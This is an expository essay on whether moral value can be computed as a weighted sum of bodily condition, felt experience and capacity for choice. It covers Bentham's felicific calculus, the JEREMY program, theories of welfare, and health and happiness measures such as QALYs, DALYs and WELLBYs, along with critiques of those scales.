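# Can moral value be computed from physical well-being, subjective experience and capacity for choice?

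## What a weighted model of moral value is

A weighted model of moral value is a formula for calculating how much something matters morally. Someone rates a being on several features, multiplies each rating by a weight for that feature's importance, and adds up the products. The features in the version discussed here are bodily condition, felt experience and capacity for choice. The model comes from utilitarianism, the view that morality requires people to bring about as much well-being as possible. Its recent development has been in machine ethics, a field between philosophy and computer science whose researchers try to build ethical considerations into programs.

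The three features come from *A Computational Basis for Morality* (2017), a short, informal blog post that its writer introduced as "a fling". It carries no authority, but it states the idea plainly. It proposes three things for a computer to take into account when making moral calculations. Physical well-being is the actual state of a body compared with its expected state. Subjective experience covers happiness, satisfaction and any other favourable assessment of one's own circumstances. Capacity for decision making is the extent to which someone can decide freely without suffering consequences, together with how bad the consequences are. As a precedent, the post offers "Life, Liberty, and the pursuit of Happiness" from the US Declaration of Independence, which matches the three features fairly well.

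The post contains no weights and no formula. The simplest way to turn it into something a computer could run is the additive model:

V = wB·B + wE·E + wC·C

B, E and C are the scores for body, experience and choice, and wB, wE and wC are their weights. If each score runs from 0 to 10 and the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, a person with a body score of 6, an experience score of 8 and a choice score of 4 gets 1.8 + 4.0 + 0.8 = 6.6. These numbers are invented, and nothing in the post favours them over others, but any choice of weights determines how much of one feature makes up for a loss in another. If this person lost all capacity for choice, so that C fell from 4 to 0, a rise in E from 8 to 9.6 would keep V at 6.6.

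### Bentham's calculus

The idea of calculating moral value is much older than computers. The eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson advertised "a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality" in the subtitle of his *Inquiry*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*. The best-known attempt appears in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by Jeremy Bentham, the English jurist and reformer who gave utilitarianism its name.

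Bentham held that pleasure was the only good and pain the only evil, so he needed a way to measure them. The value of a pleasure to one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity (how soon it will come). Judging an act also requires considering the pleasure's fecundity, the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow, and its purity, the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not. The seventh dimension, extent, is the number of people the act affects.

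Bentham then described how to evaluate an act. For each person whose interests the act affects, we add up the values of all the pleasures it seems likely to produce, both immediately and later. We do the same for the pains and subtract that total from the first. The balance is the act's good or bad tendency for that person. We then add up everyone's balances.

Bentham wrote no equation, but Lander University's teaching page *The Hedonistic Calculus* supplies part of one. Intensity times duration gives the magnitude of a pleasure, which is then multiplied by its probability and by a factor for nearness in time. A pleasure of intensity 6 that lasts two hours and has a 50% chance of happening is worth 6 × 2 × 0.5 = 6, before any discount for delay. The page leaves how to include purity and extent as an open question for the class.

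Bentham measured several aspects of a single good, and on the teaching page's reading those aspects multiply, so a pleasure that lasts no time at all is worth nothing, however intense. The additive model instead sums three different goods, so a zero on one of them removes only that term from the total.

Bentham did not think that people could go through all this before each decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015), he offered the procedure, usually called the "felicific calculus" though the name is not his, as a model of the ideal calculation, which real deliberation could approach more or less closely. Quinn's *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013) argues that for Bentham giving up calculation meant giving up reason, but that he knew a legislator can learn about other people's pleasures only indirectly. Quinn also cites a manuscript note in which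 Bentham observed that money comes in countable parts, but that "pleasure or pain itself is not" divisible in that way.

### JEREMY

About two centuries later, the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wrote a program to do Bentham's sums and named it JEREMY. It is based on hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the available one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone equally. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how the program works. The user types in an action and the name of a person it affects, then grades the effect on a five-point scale from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", which the program scores as 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2. The user also picks a likelihood, which can be very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely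 (0.2). Once the user has done this for every person and action, the program multiplies each score by its likelihood, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total. If there is a tie, it displays all the winners, which the theory counts as equally correct.

In an invented example, Ana is deciding whether to spend Sunday afternoon practising the drums or going for a walk. She would very likely enjoy drumming a great deal, and she has a fair chance of enjoying the walk somewhat. Ben, next door, would very likely find the drums somewhat unpleasant. Carla, upstairs, works nights and would hate them, but she is probably away.

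| | Practise the drums | Go for a walk |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Ben | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 |
| Carla | −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 |
| Net pleasure | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The walk wins by a tenth of a point. If Ana had rated Carla as "somewhat" rather than "very" displeased, drumming would have scored 0.6 and won. Because the grades are so coarse, changing a single rating can change the result in a close case.

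JEREMY uses a simplified version of Bentham's calculus. Its likelihood input corresponds to his certainty, and adding over people covers extent. A single grade for amount covers both intensity and duration, and the input screen has no separate fields for propinquity, fecundity or purity. JEREMY is also narrower than the additive model because it has only the experience term. It scores the change an action would make to someone's experience, whereas the blogger describes B, E and C as levels.

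Anderson and colleagues thought that an ideal program of this kind might well follow hedonistic act utilitarianism better than a person does, because it would do the arithmetic strictly, be impartial and consider every possible action. They gave up the approach because the theory can permit killing one person to save five, which most ethicists find unacceptable. Their later program, MedEthEx, weighed several duties against one another in medical cases.

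### Which theory of welfare the features fit

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life or a moment goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers usually divide theories of welfare into hedonist, desire and objective list theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* covers the standard objections to each. Not every theory gives equal support to counting physical well-being, subjective experience and capacity for choice.

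Hedonists think welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, so they would keep only E. A broken leg is bad because it hurts and because it prevents the person from enjoying other things. E already includes both effects, so giving B a separate weight counts the harm twice. The familiar objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing that you were plugged in. Most people who refuse to plug in seem to care about something besides how life feels. Hedonists can answer that people get more pleasure when they pursue things for their own sake, which would explain the reluctance without showing that anything besides experience has value.

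On a desire theory, welfare consists in getting what one wants, and none of the three features quite measures that. C seems closest, because economists often infer people's preferences from their choices, but the blogger defines C by how free a person is to choose, and someone with many options may want something that is not among them. A desire theorist would need a fourth quantity, satisfied desires, and could use the existing scores only as evidence for it. John Rawls described a hard case for desire theories, a brilliant mathematician who, fully informed about the alternatives, wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be the best life for her, while others think the case refutes desire theories.

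Objective list theorists hold that certain things, typically including knowledge and friendship, are good for people apart from any pleasure or satisfied desire they bring. Some philosophers add autonomy, and health is a plausible candidate too. Only this one of the three families can include B, E and C together, so the additive model makes most sense as an objective list with three entries. That list seems incomplete by Aristotle's test, which is that nothing one could add to a complete account of the good would improve it. A person with a healthy body, pleasant days and plenty of options seems better off with friends, even if they add no pleasure. The list is also open to the charge of élitism, because a man who neither wants nor enjoys a wider range of choices still gets a higher V when he has them, and one can fairly ask how his life has improved.

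The choice of theory also affects which beings can have a score at all. If hedonism is true, a being that feels nothing has no welfare to measure. *Artificial Persons* (2026) reports an argument by Moret (2025) that advanced AI systems have a non-negligible chance of having welfare under all three kinds of theory. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that some existing systems may well have welfare already, but concedes that nobody may ever find out whether hedonism is correct.

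### What the score rates

Suppose the person who scored 6.6 has an operation and wakes up in pain, confined to bed, with scores of 2, 2 and 1. V is now 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.8. This low number is a reason to help her if V measures how well she is doing, but a reason to help somebody else first if it measures how much she matters.

So it matters a great deal what the number rates. It might rate a state of affairs, such as the condition of one patient or of everyone in the hospital, an action, as JEREMY's totals do, or a being. A number that rates a being is a claim about its moral status. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and philosophers call such a being a moral patient. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for testing the moral behaviour of artificial agents, describes the same idea as being worthy of direct moral concern and makes subjective experience central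 to it. Bentham's remark that the question about animals is whether they can suffer is also about which beings count, since a being that can suffer has that capacity however well or badly it is doing at the moment.

The 2017 post shifts between these. It starts with conditions that bear on how well someone is doing. It then proposes sorting a computer's list of known people by their capacity to experience the three features, a ranking under which a mother would save her children before her parents. It ends by discussing policing. Hutcheson's formula rates something different, the agent's character. Lapham's Quarterly gives it as b = (m + i)/a, where b is benevolence, m the amount of good, i interest and a ability, so the same good done by someone with less ability shows more benevolence. Bentham had no need for such a score, because he thought the utility of an act depends on its consequences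 and not on its motive.

Recent formal work keeps states and actions apart more carefully. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, start with a welfare function U for the state of the world at one moment. It has a term for each morally relevant entity and a further term for each pair in which one directly influences the other, so that relationships can carry value of their own. The value of a course of action is then a sum over time:

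M* = U(s₀) + γU(s₁) + γ²U(s₂) + …

The actions bring about the states s₀, s₁, s₂, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a unit of welfare ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of a unit now. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) similarly assigns moral worth to states, and its planner evaluates whole policies on the explicit assumption that worth is additive.

To score actions from scores for states, one therefore needs a forecast of what each action will lead to and a rule for choosing, usually "pick the highest". One can accept the additive model as a description of how people are faring and still reject that rule. Calling V "moral value" is a further commitment. Giving money to charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is a separate question. A complete account of everyone's welfare leaves out nothing of value only if welfarism, the view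 that well-being is the sole ultimate value, is true.

### Three senses of "computable"

Calling a moral quantity computable can mean that someone has specified it precisely, that some procedure would calculate it given unlimited time, or that a real machine could calculate it before the answer stops being useful.

The 2017 proposal is imprecise because it has no scale for bodily condition, no unit for choice and no weights. The additive model specifies how to combine the scores but not what scales to use. Anderson and colleagues think this kind of work is good for ethics regardless of what happens to the machines, because making a theory precise enough to compute, they write, "will likely sharpen and revise the theory itself". The drum example supports them a little, since nobody can fill in the table without deciding whether a small chance of making Carla miserable should count for less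 than the near certainty of annoying Ben.

A problem can be precisely defined and still have no algorithm that solves it. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks for a way to determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) also uses this example. Every program either stops or does not, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can give the right answer for all of them. A weighted sum of three numbers, by contrast, can always be calculated.

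Stenseke uses a salad bar to illustrate how time limits computation. Suppose you want to make the best possible salad from 30 ingredients. If the tastes simply added up, you could consider each ingredient once and take everything you like. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious and still taste disgusting together, so the only sure method is to consider every combination. There are 1,073,741,823 of them, and at one per second that takes about 34 years. The additive model avoids this problem because its running time grows in proportion to the number of beings. This makes it attractive to programmers, but has no bearing on whether moral value really is additive.

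In *Bounded Morality*, whether M* can be computed depends on which of the three senses is meant. M* has an exact definition. If the welfare function has upper and lower limits and a computer can evaluate it, the later terms of the sum shrink towards zero, and a machine with unlimited time and a full description of the world could approximate the true value as closely as anyone liked. Kanwal and colleagues say that actual agents cannot evaluate M* exactly. They have to group beings together and stop looking ahead at some point.

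JEREMY is computable in all three senses, once it has its inputs. *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) later summed up the early work as showing that a program can compute the right action under a well-known ethical theory. That is correct for the arithmetic. *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) adds that the theory needs some scale for the intensity and duration of pleasure, and that a human being would need the same information to follow it. In JEREMY, the scale is the user's own sense of the difference between "very" and "somewhat", which the program cannot check.

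## Scoring physical well-being

Health economists have scored bodily condition since the early 1970s, so there is already practical work on measuring B. Their main unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines how long people live with how good their health is. A year in perfect health is worth 1 QALY, being dead is worth 0, and a year in poorer health is usually worth something in between.

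Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) can be used to compare very different treatments. Counting measles cases doesn't measure the value of treating hepatitis, but as Turner, Chua and colleagues explain in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (2026), a measles vaccine and a hepatitis drug both produce QALYs. A health service can then compare how many each produces for the same money.

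### From a questionnaire to a QALY

The process usually starts with a questionnaire. One of the most widely used, the EQ-5D-5L, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The patient rates each on five levels, from no problems to extreme problems. The answers form one of 3,125 possible five-digit codes, from 11111 for full health to 55555 for the worst state. A table called a value set, which is a small additive model, then turns the code into a single number. It does this by subtracting an amount for each problem, according to ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), a press release from a professional society for health economists.

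The amounts come from interviews with the public, often using a method called time trade-off. An interviewer describes a state of health and asks the respondent to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying. The interviewer then describes a shorter life in full health and varies its length until the respondent finds the two lives equally good. If that happens at seven years, the respondent values the state at 7/10 = 0.7. Someone who would give up only one of the ten years to avoid the state values it at 0.9.

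Values can also go below zero, because people think some states are worse than being dead. If a state has a value of −0.5, two years of full health followed by four years in that state add up to 2 − 2 = 0, the same score as dying now.

To produce the current UK value set, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults about 102 of the states and used a statistical model to estimate values for the rest (*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, 2026). The worst state scored −0.567, compared with −0.285 in an earlier value set for England (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, *EQ-5D population norms for England*, 2026). When Cheng and colleagues applied the new values to a 2017 survey of adults living in private households, 1.2% of the adults scored below zero.

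Suppose a patient would live for five years at a quality weight of 0.6 without treatment, which is 3 QALYs. Surgery would give her ten years at 0.7, or 7 QALYs, and a drug would give her eight years at 0.9, or 7.2. The drug therefore gains her 4.2 QALYs, compared with 4.0 for surgery. Multiplying years by quality assumes that a state has the same value however long it lasts, and that people are neutral about risk, so that one extra year for certain is as good as a 50% chance of two. Turner and colleagues report that studies of survival gambles consistently find that people are not neutral. The patient may also sensibly choose surgery if she badly wants to see her daughter finish school in nine years, because the drug would give her only eight.

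The result also depends on the value set. If the value of life after surgery were 0.75 instead of 0.7, surgery would score higher, at 7.5 to 7.2. Scores shifted in a similar way when the UK replaced its values from the early 1990s. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service in England, has used the new values since August 2026. Before the switch, researchers recalculated 39 of its past decisions. ISPOR reports that the average QALY gain rose by 12.5% for cancer drugs and fell by 37.5% for drugs that improve quality of life in other diseases without extending life.

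Both calculations used the same drugs and patients. The results probably differ because the new table gives higher values to many states of imperfect health, so extra years in those states count for more and relieving them counts for less. NICE found that the cost of each QALY rose by a median of 59% for drugs that only improve quality of life, including treatments for migraine and psoriasis. It cautions that this figure comes from only 11 estimates, and that most of the gains were so small that a modest price cut could offset the change.

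One could multiply these values by ten to use them in the additive model, so that 0.7 becomes a B of 7. States worse than death would then score below the scale's minimum. The baselines also differ, because the 2017 blog post compares a body with its expected state and QALYs compare it with perfect health. An 85-year-old with the stiff joints typical of that age gets full marks by the blogger's definition but a lower score on the EQ-5D.

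### DALYs and disability weights

The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures health lost rather than gained. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. Researchers multiply the years lived with a condition by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), then add the years lost to early death. If a woman lives for ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 and then dies 30 years early, the total is 2 + 30 = 32 DALYs.

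The main user is the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), which reports the latest round, GBD 2023, estimates that the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023. The methods closely follow those of the 2021 round, for which IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2021 (GBD 2021) Disability Weights* covers 440 health states. *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study* (2026) gives the current weights as 0.441 for migraine, 0.223 for headaches caused by overusing medication and 0.037 for tension-type headache. These weights apply to time spent with symptoms, so a person who has a migraine a tenth of the time loses about 0.044 of a healthy year each year.

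In the 1990s, a panel of ten health experts set the weights by evaluating 483 health states, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. After much criticism, the GBD researchers surveyed the public instead. In *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015) combined answers from more than 60,000 people. About half answered through internet panels in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. The rest took part in household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania, took part in a telephone survey in the United States, or answered online outside those panels.

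Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people and said which one was healthier. If nearly everyone picks the same person, the two conditions must be far apart in severity, and if opinion splits evenly, they must be close. These answers give the distances between conditions but not their distance from death. To measure that, the researchers used a second question, in which people compared programmes that save lives with programmes that improve health. The European answers to the second question did not seem valid, so the researchers relied on answers from the earlier surveys.

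The wording of the descriptions made a great deal of difference. For some conditions the researchers added an effect that the original description had left out:

| Condition | Effect added to the description | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete hearing loss | Psychological effects of isolation | 0.033 | 0.215 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, treated | Incontinence | 0.047 | 0.296 |
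| Spinal cord injury at the neck, treated | Incontinence | 0.369 | 0.589 |

The weights also vary by place. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports the results of putting the same kind of question to 37,318 people in Japan. Of the 226 weights that could be compared with the global ones, 55 differed by more than a factor of two. A computer could store these weights to three decimal places, but the second digit often depends on who answered and what they read.

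### Adaptation

People living with a disability often rate their lives higher than outsiders would, whether they use a life-satisfaction scale or value their own state of health. Turner and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's example of paraplegia. Losing the use of one's legs is terrible at first, but the effect can lessen as people adapt, fit the condition into their lives and think about it less. Members of the public who imagine the injury may picture the first weeks after it rather than life years later.

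Part of this is probably a simple mistake by outsiders. People learn new skills, change jobs and find other things they enjoy, and their lives really get better. But a rating can also rise because its meaning has changed. A man who gives his health 8 out of 10 may mean that it is good considering his injury. Or he may have stopped wanting things he can no longer do, and he may still have lost something even if he no longer minds. We can't tell from the rating alone which of these has happened.

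People disagree about whether patients or the public should value health states. Patients know what the condition is like. The public pays for the health service, and most of its members have no personal stake in how one particular illness scores. Many agencies compromise by having the public value the states on a general questionnaire while patients report which state they are in. This still leaves the public to decide how bad it is to be unable to walk, although the disagreement is about who should make that judgment. Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, gave patients a larger role by building weights from the EQ-5D answers that 29,770 injured people gave about their own health.

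Using patients' values instead of the public's would not always help patients, because rating life with a disability more highly strengthens the case for saving their lives but weakens the case for treating the disability. Suppose the public values life with a disability at 0.5 and the people who have it value it at 0.8. Keeping one of them alive for another ten years gains 5 QALYs at the public's value and 8 at the patients'. Curing the disability for ten years gains 5 QALYs at the public's value and only 2 at the patients'.

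### Do QALYs discriminate against disabled people?

If life with a disability is given a value of 0.5, ten more years for a disabled person count half as much as ten more years for someone in full health. Critics object that this is discrimination, because someone who already has a disability then has a weaker claim to life-saving treatment because of it. Older people face a similar problem because they have fewer years to gain.

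Defenders often reply, correctly, that a QALY counts the same whoever gets it. But the objection is about treating people equally, which is not the same as treating QALYs equally.

I

 think

 a better reply is that the low value is also what justifies spending money on the disability. If paraplegia had a value of 1, preventing or curing it would gain no QALYs at all. A health service could avoid this by giving every added year of life full value and still counting improvements in health separately. But then ten extra years in severe pain would earn as much as ten comfortable ones, and few patients would see those as equally good.

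Defenders can also point out that NICE approves treatments for everyone with a condition, whereas doctors allocating organs must choose between individual patients. This answers only part of the charge, because a life-saving treatment still scores fewer QALYs if the people who need it tend to be disabled.

Another response is to adjust the totals. NICE multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 when a condition is severe enough, so ten years at 0.5 could count as 8.5 QALYs instead of 5. The multiplier reflects a judgement about fairness, which time trade-off interviews don't measure. It depends on how much health the condition being treated takes away, so it doesn't help a person with a long-standing disability who needs treatment for a less severe illness. When NICE proposed the new value set, it accepted that people with certain chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, and defended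 the change as an improvement in method.

### Does bodily condition matter in itself?

The additive model needs B to measure something that E and C leave out, which the EQ-5D does poorly. Pain and anxiety are experiences, while problems with self-care or usual activities limit what a person can do. If B were taken directly from this questionnaire, depression would lower both B and E. The overlap may have grown, since Rowen and colleagues found that anxiety or depression and usual activities affect the new UK values more than they did the old ones.

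Disability weights look more suitable for scoring physical well-being because the survey asks only who is healthier, but people seem to judge health partly by how a condition feels. The weight for complete hearing loss rose more than sixfold after the description mentioned isolation. Since 2010, the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) researchers have intended the weights to measure lost health, not lost well-being, and critics complain that this undervalues conditions such as blindness.

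One could instead use purely physical measurements, such as lung capacity or a joint's range of movement. This would keep B separate from the other scores, but what they measure might still matter only through its effects on experience and choice.

If physical well-being matters only through its effects on experience and choice, the model counts the same harm twice. With the weights from the earlier example (0.3, 0.5 and 0.2), a broken leg that lowers B by 4, E by 3 and C by 2 lowers V by 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 3.1. A bereavement that lowers E and C by the same amounts but doesn't change B lowers V by only 1.9. On this view the two are equally bad, so the extra 1.2 is an error. Making wB smaller reduces the error, but only setting wB to zero removes it.

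Some cases support that view. Suppose one of a man's kidneys stops working, the other does everything he needs, and he dies at ninety without ever finding out. His B was lower for years, but it is hard to say how his life was worse. Or suppose a woman is permanently unconscious but her body is otherwise in good condition. With a B of 8 and zeros for experience and choice, she scores 2.4, more than the 1.8 of the patient who woke from her operation in pain. An objective list theorist can insist that health is good in itself, but would have to accept results like these or give B a very small weight.

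Daniel Hausman offers a reason to value health that doesn't depend on how it feels. As Fritts explains in *Well-Being and Moral Constraints*, Hausman's book *Valuing Health* (2015) describes Jill, a dancer who falls ill and must choose between a drug that would moderately impair her thinking and one that would moderately impair her flexibility. Hausman argues that Jill should probably take the first because she has built her life around dancing, though most people might prefer the second. On his view, the value of each state of health depends on how far it would help or hinder the activities central to her life.

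A standard value set gives stiff joints the same number whether the patient is a dancer or an accountant. Hausman can agree that the two are equally healthy, since he thinks a person's goals affect how good their health is much less than they affect how good that health is for them. But then no single wB will be right for both people.

Fritts objects that Hausman's account places no moral limits on the activities it considers. On that account, a devoted cannibal would apparently be worse off with soft teeth than with a missing leg. This is awkward for any theory of well-being, and more so for a formula meant to compute moral value.

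Even if Hausman is right, B may not belong in the sum. On Fritts's reading, some objective goods, such as clean water, are background conditions for a good life and never increase well-being on their own. If a working body is such a good, a program should use its condition to predict what a person will be able to do and feel, not count it as a further benefit. The additive model would then need a broader C, because the blogger's version measures how freely Jill can decide to dance but not whether her joints allow it.

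## Measuring how good or bad a person's experience is

If a healthy body matters mainly because of what it lets people do and feel, then much of the additive model's result must depend on E, the score for felt experience. But the model multiplies E by a weight and adds the result to other numbers, which makes sense only for certain kinds of number.

An ordinal scale gives only the order. Places in a race show who finished sooner, but not whether the gap was a second or an hour. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the thing measured. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. On a ratio scale, zero also means none of the thing measured, so 10 minutes is twice as long as 5.

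The additive model needs at least an interval scale. In the first worked example, a rise in E from 8 to 9.6 made up for losing all capacity for choice. That calculation assumes that this rise is the same improvement as a rise from 2 to 3.6. Comparing how happy two people are requires more than an interval scale. In *The comparability of subjective scales*, the philosopher Michael Plant notes that two people's scales could have units of the same size but start at different levels. We could then say whose happiness had risen more, but not who was happier.

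The 2017 blog post puts happiness and satisfaction under one heading, but researchers usually measure them separately. A person can be satisfied with her life and still feel miserable on a particular afternoon.

### Sampling feelings as they happen

In experience sampling, researchers send prompts to people's phones at random times and ask how good or bad they feel at that moment. Random timing makes the answers representative of the whole day if people respond to the prompts. Someone having a family argument will probably ignore the phone, so some of the worst moments go unrecorded. A cheaper alternative is to ask people to divide the previous day into episodes and rate each one, but those ratings rely on memory.

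The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed building a measure of happiness out of such moments. If u(t) is how good or bad a person feels at time t, with zero as neutral, then the total for a period is the area under the curve:

Total = ∫ u(t) dt

This measure is Bentham's intensity times duration, except that the intensity can vary over time. An hour at −6 followed by half an hour at −2 comes to −6 − 1 = −7, which is worse than the hour at −6 alone.

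People's judgments of a past experience often differ from the sum of how they felt at each moment. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues published in 1993, volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed slightly but still hurt. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, which contained more pain but had a milder ending. People seem to remember an episode mostly by its worst moment and its end.

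For a hedonist, this is a good reason to prefer sampling to memory, since the volunteers chose more pain because they remembered it inaccurately. If a milder memory makes later moments better, the integral can count those moments too. But it gives the same total to a life that improves and a life that declines if both contain the same moments in a different order. Anyone who thinks the order matters will want another measure besides the integral.

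The integral also needs a ratio scale. One minute at 6 counts as much as three minutes at 2, so a 6 must be three times as intense as a 2. Pleasure and pain must share the scale so that one can cancel the other. Lu-Lerner (2020), in *How Well Can We Measure Well-Being?*, doubts that a single axis can represent the many kinds of happiness and suffering.

### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

Governments mostly rely on a simpler question, such as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", which people answer from 0 to 10. The wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point on this scale for one person for one year. A counselling service that raises 100 people's satisfaction by half a point for two years produces 100 × 0.5 × 2 = 100 WELLBYs. In its 2021 guidance, the UK Treasury valued one WELLBY at about £13,000 in 2019 prices, so the service would be worth about £1.3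 million.

A WELLBY can cover loneliness, debt or a noisy street, which the EQ-5D questionnaire picks up only through their effects on health. The life-satisfaction question behind it is also cheap enough to ask hundreds of thousands of people. But the answers are rough. Barrington-Leigh (2024) shows that many people round their answers to a few favourite numbers, and that less educated people tend to do this more. This helps explain why earlier researchers found that education seemed to do little or nothing for life satisfaction once they adjusted for income.

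Comparing longer lives with better ones also requires knowing the neutral point on the satisfaction scale, where life is neither good nor bad for the person. Suppose a treatment gives someone ten more years at a satisfaction of 6. It gains 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, 40 if it is 2, and only 10 if it is 5. Therapy that lifts somebody else from 4 to 6 for ten years gains 20 WELLBYs wherever the neutral point is. Whether the therapy does more good than extending a life therefore depends on the neutral point, and Plant says that its location on real surveys is still an open question.

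Life satisfaction poses a particular problem for the additive model because people take their health and freedom into account when they judge how their lives are going. An E based on their answers would already include much of B and C, so the model would count both twice. Momentary feelings fit the formula better, though data on them are harder to collect.

### Bond and Lang's objection

Suppose two people in one town both rate their happiness at 6, while two people in another town answer 3 and 10. The second town has the higher average, 6.5 to 6. But perhaps the steps near the top of the scale are smaller, and the 10 should count as only an 8. The second town's average is then 5.5, and the first town is happier. If the answers are only ordinal, meaning that they rank levels of happiness without showing how far apart they are, they give us no reason to prefer either set of numbers.

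The economists Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, took this argument much further. Many surveys offer only three answers, so each answer covers a range of happiness. Their point is easiest to see in one of their invented examples:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B has more people who gave the top answer and fewer who gave the bottom one than Group A, so its average score is higher whatever numbers we assign to the three answers. To estimate the happiness behind the answers, researchers commonly assume that it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If we set the boundaries between the answers at 0 and 1, average happiness is about 0.50 in A and 0.60 in B. Happiness also varies more in B, with a standard deviation of 0.68 against 0.59, so B's unhappiest members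 are estimated to be less happy than A's.

Replacing every level of happiness x with −e^(−2x) keeps everyone in the same order, but widens the gaps between unhappy people and narrows the gaps between happy people. The averages become roughly −0.75 for A and −0.77 for B, so A is now the happier group. The three-answer survey fits both versions equally well.

The trick works in general. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average after replacing x with −e^(−cx) is

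−e^(−cμ + c²σ²/2)

As c increases, the σ term grows faster than the μ term, so the more spread-out group eventually ranks lower. If the group with the lower average is more spread out, applying e^(cx) raises it above the other instead. The ranking can be reversed unless the groups have exactly equal spread, which real groups almost never do.

Bond and Lang applied this to some well-known findings. One is the Easterlin paradox, the observation that richer people are happier than poorer people but countries don't seem to become happier as they grow richer. Another is that American women's happiness seems to have fallen relative to men's since the 1970s. If happiness is strongly skewed, with a long tail of very unhappy people, then economic growth did raise average happiness in the United States, and women became happier relative to men. In the published version, Bond and Lang (2019) tested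 nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions needed to rank groups without assuming a shape for the distribution.

They assume, for the sake of argument, that people report their happiness accurately and all draw the boundaries in the same places, so more honest or careful answers would not solve the problem. They accept that researchers could tie the scale to an outcome, such as the risk of suicide. But the ranking might then depend on which outcome the researchers picked, and they see little reason to use the scale instead of studying that outcome directly.

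### Do people space the numbers evenly?

Bond and Lang treat happiness as ordinal, but Plant thinks feelings come in amounts, and that it makes sense to say an injection will hurt you as much as it hurts me. If he is right, some ways of spacing the points on a happiness scale are wrong, and the remaining task is to find out how people turn an amount of feeling into a number.

Plant suggests that people answer a vague question the way they expect others to answer it, because they want to be understood. The obvious convention is to treat the steps on the scale as equal and to use 10 for the happiest anyone can realistically be. If everyone does this, their answers are comparable, even though nobody has agreed on the rules. Plant concludes that researchers can treat the scales as comparable for now, but calls this tentative because the evidence is thin.

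Some of the evidence comes from what people do after they rate their satisfaction. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia for up to 34 years to test whether their satisfaction with their homes, partners, jobs and health predicted who would move, separate, change jobs or go to hospital the following year. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted this better than a set of economic and social facts, including income, education and marital status, though many of the differences were tiny. For Germans moving house, the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the economic and social facts explained 8.9%.

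Each step down the scale also went with a roughly similar rise in the chance of leaving, as one would expect if people space the numbers evenly. But the same pattern would appear if the spacing and people's readiness to leave were uneven in matching ways. For instance, someone might put up with a dull job until it became unbearable, and lower their rating only slightly until then. The results make it hard to dismiss the numbers as meaningless, but they don't show whether people space them evenly.

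In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction and then move sliders along a line until the gaps between the numbers matched how they had understood the scale. The researchers scored each person from 0, for equal gaps, to 1, for a scale with a single jump. The average was 0.174 among those who passed the checks, and about 36% said they had wanted the gaps to be exactly equal.

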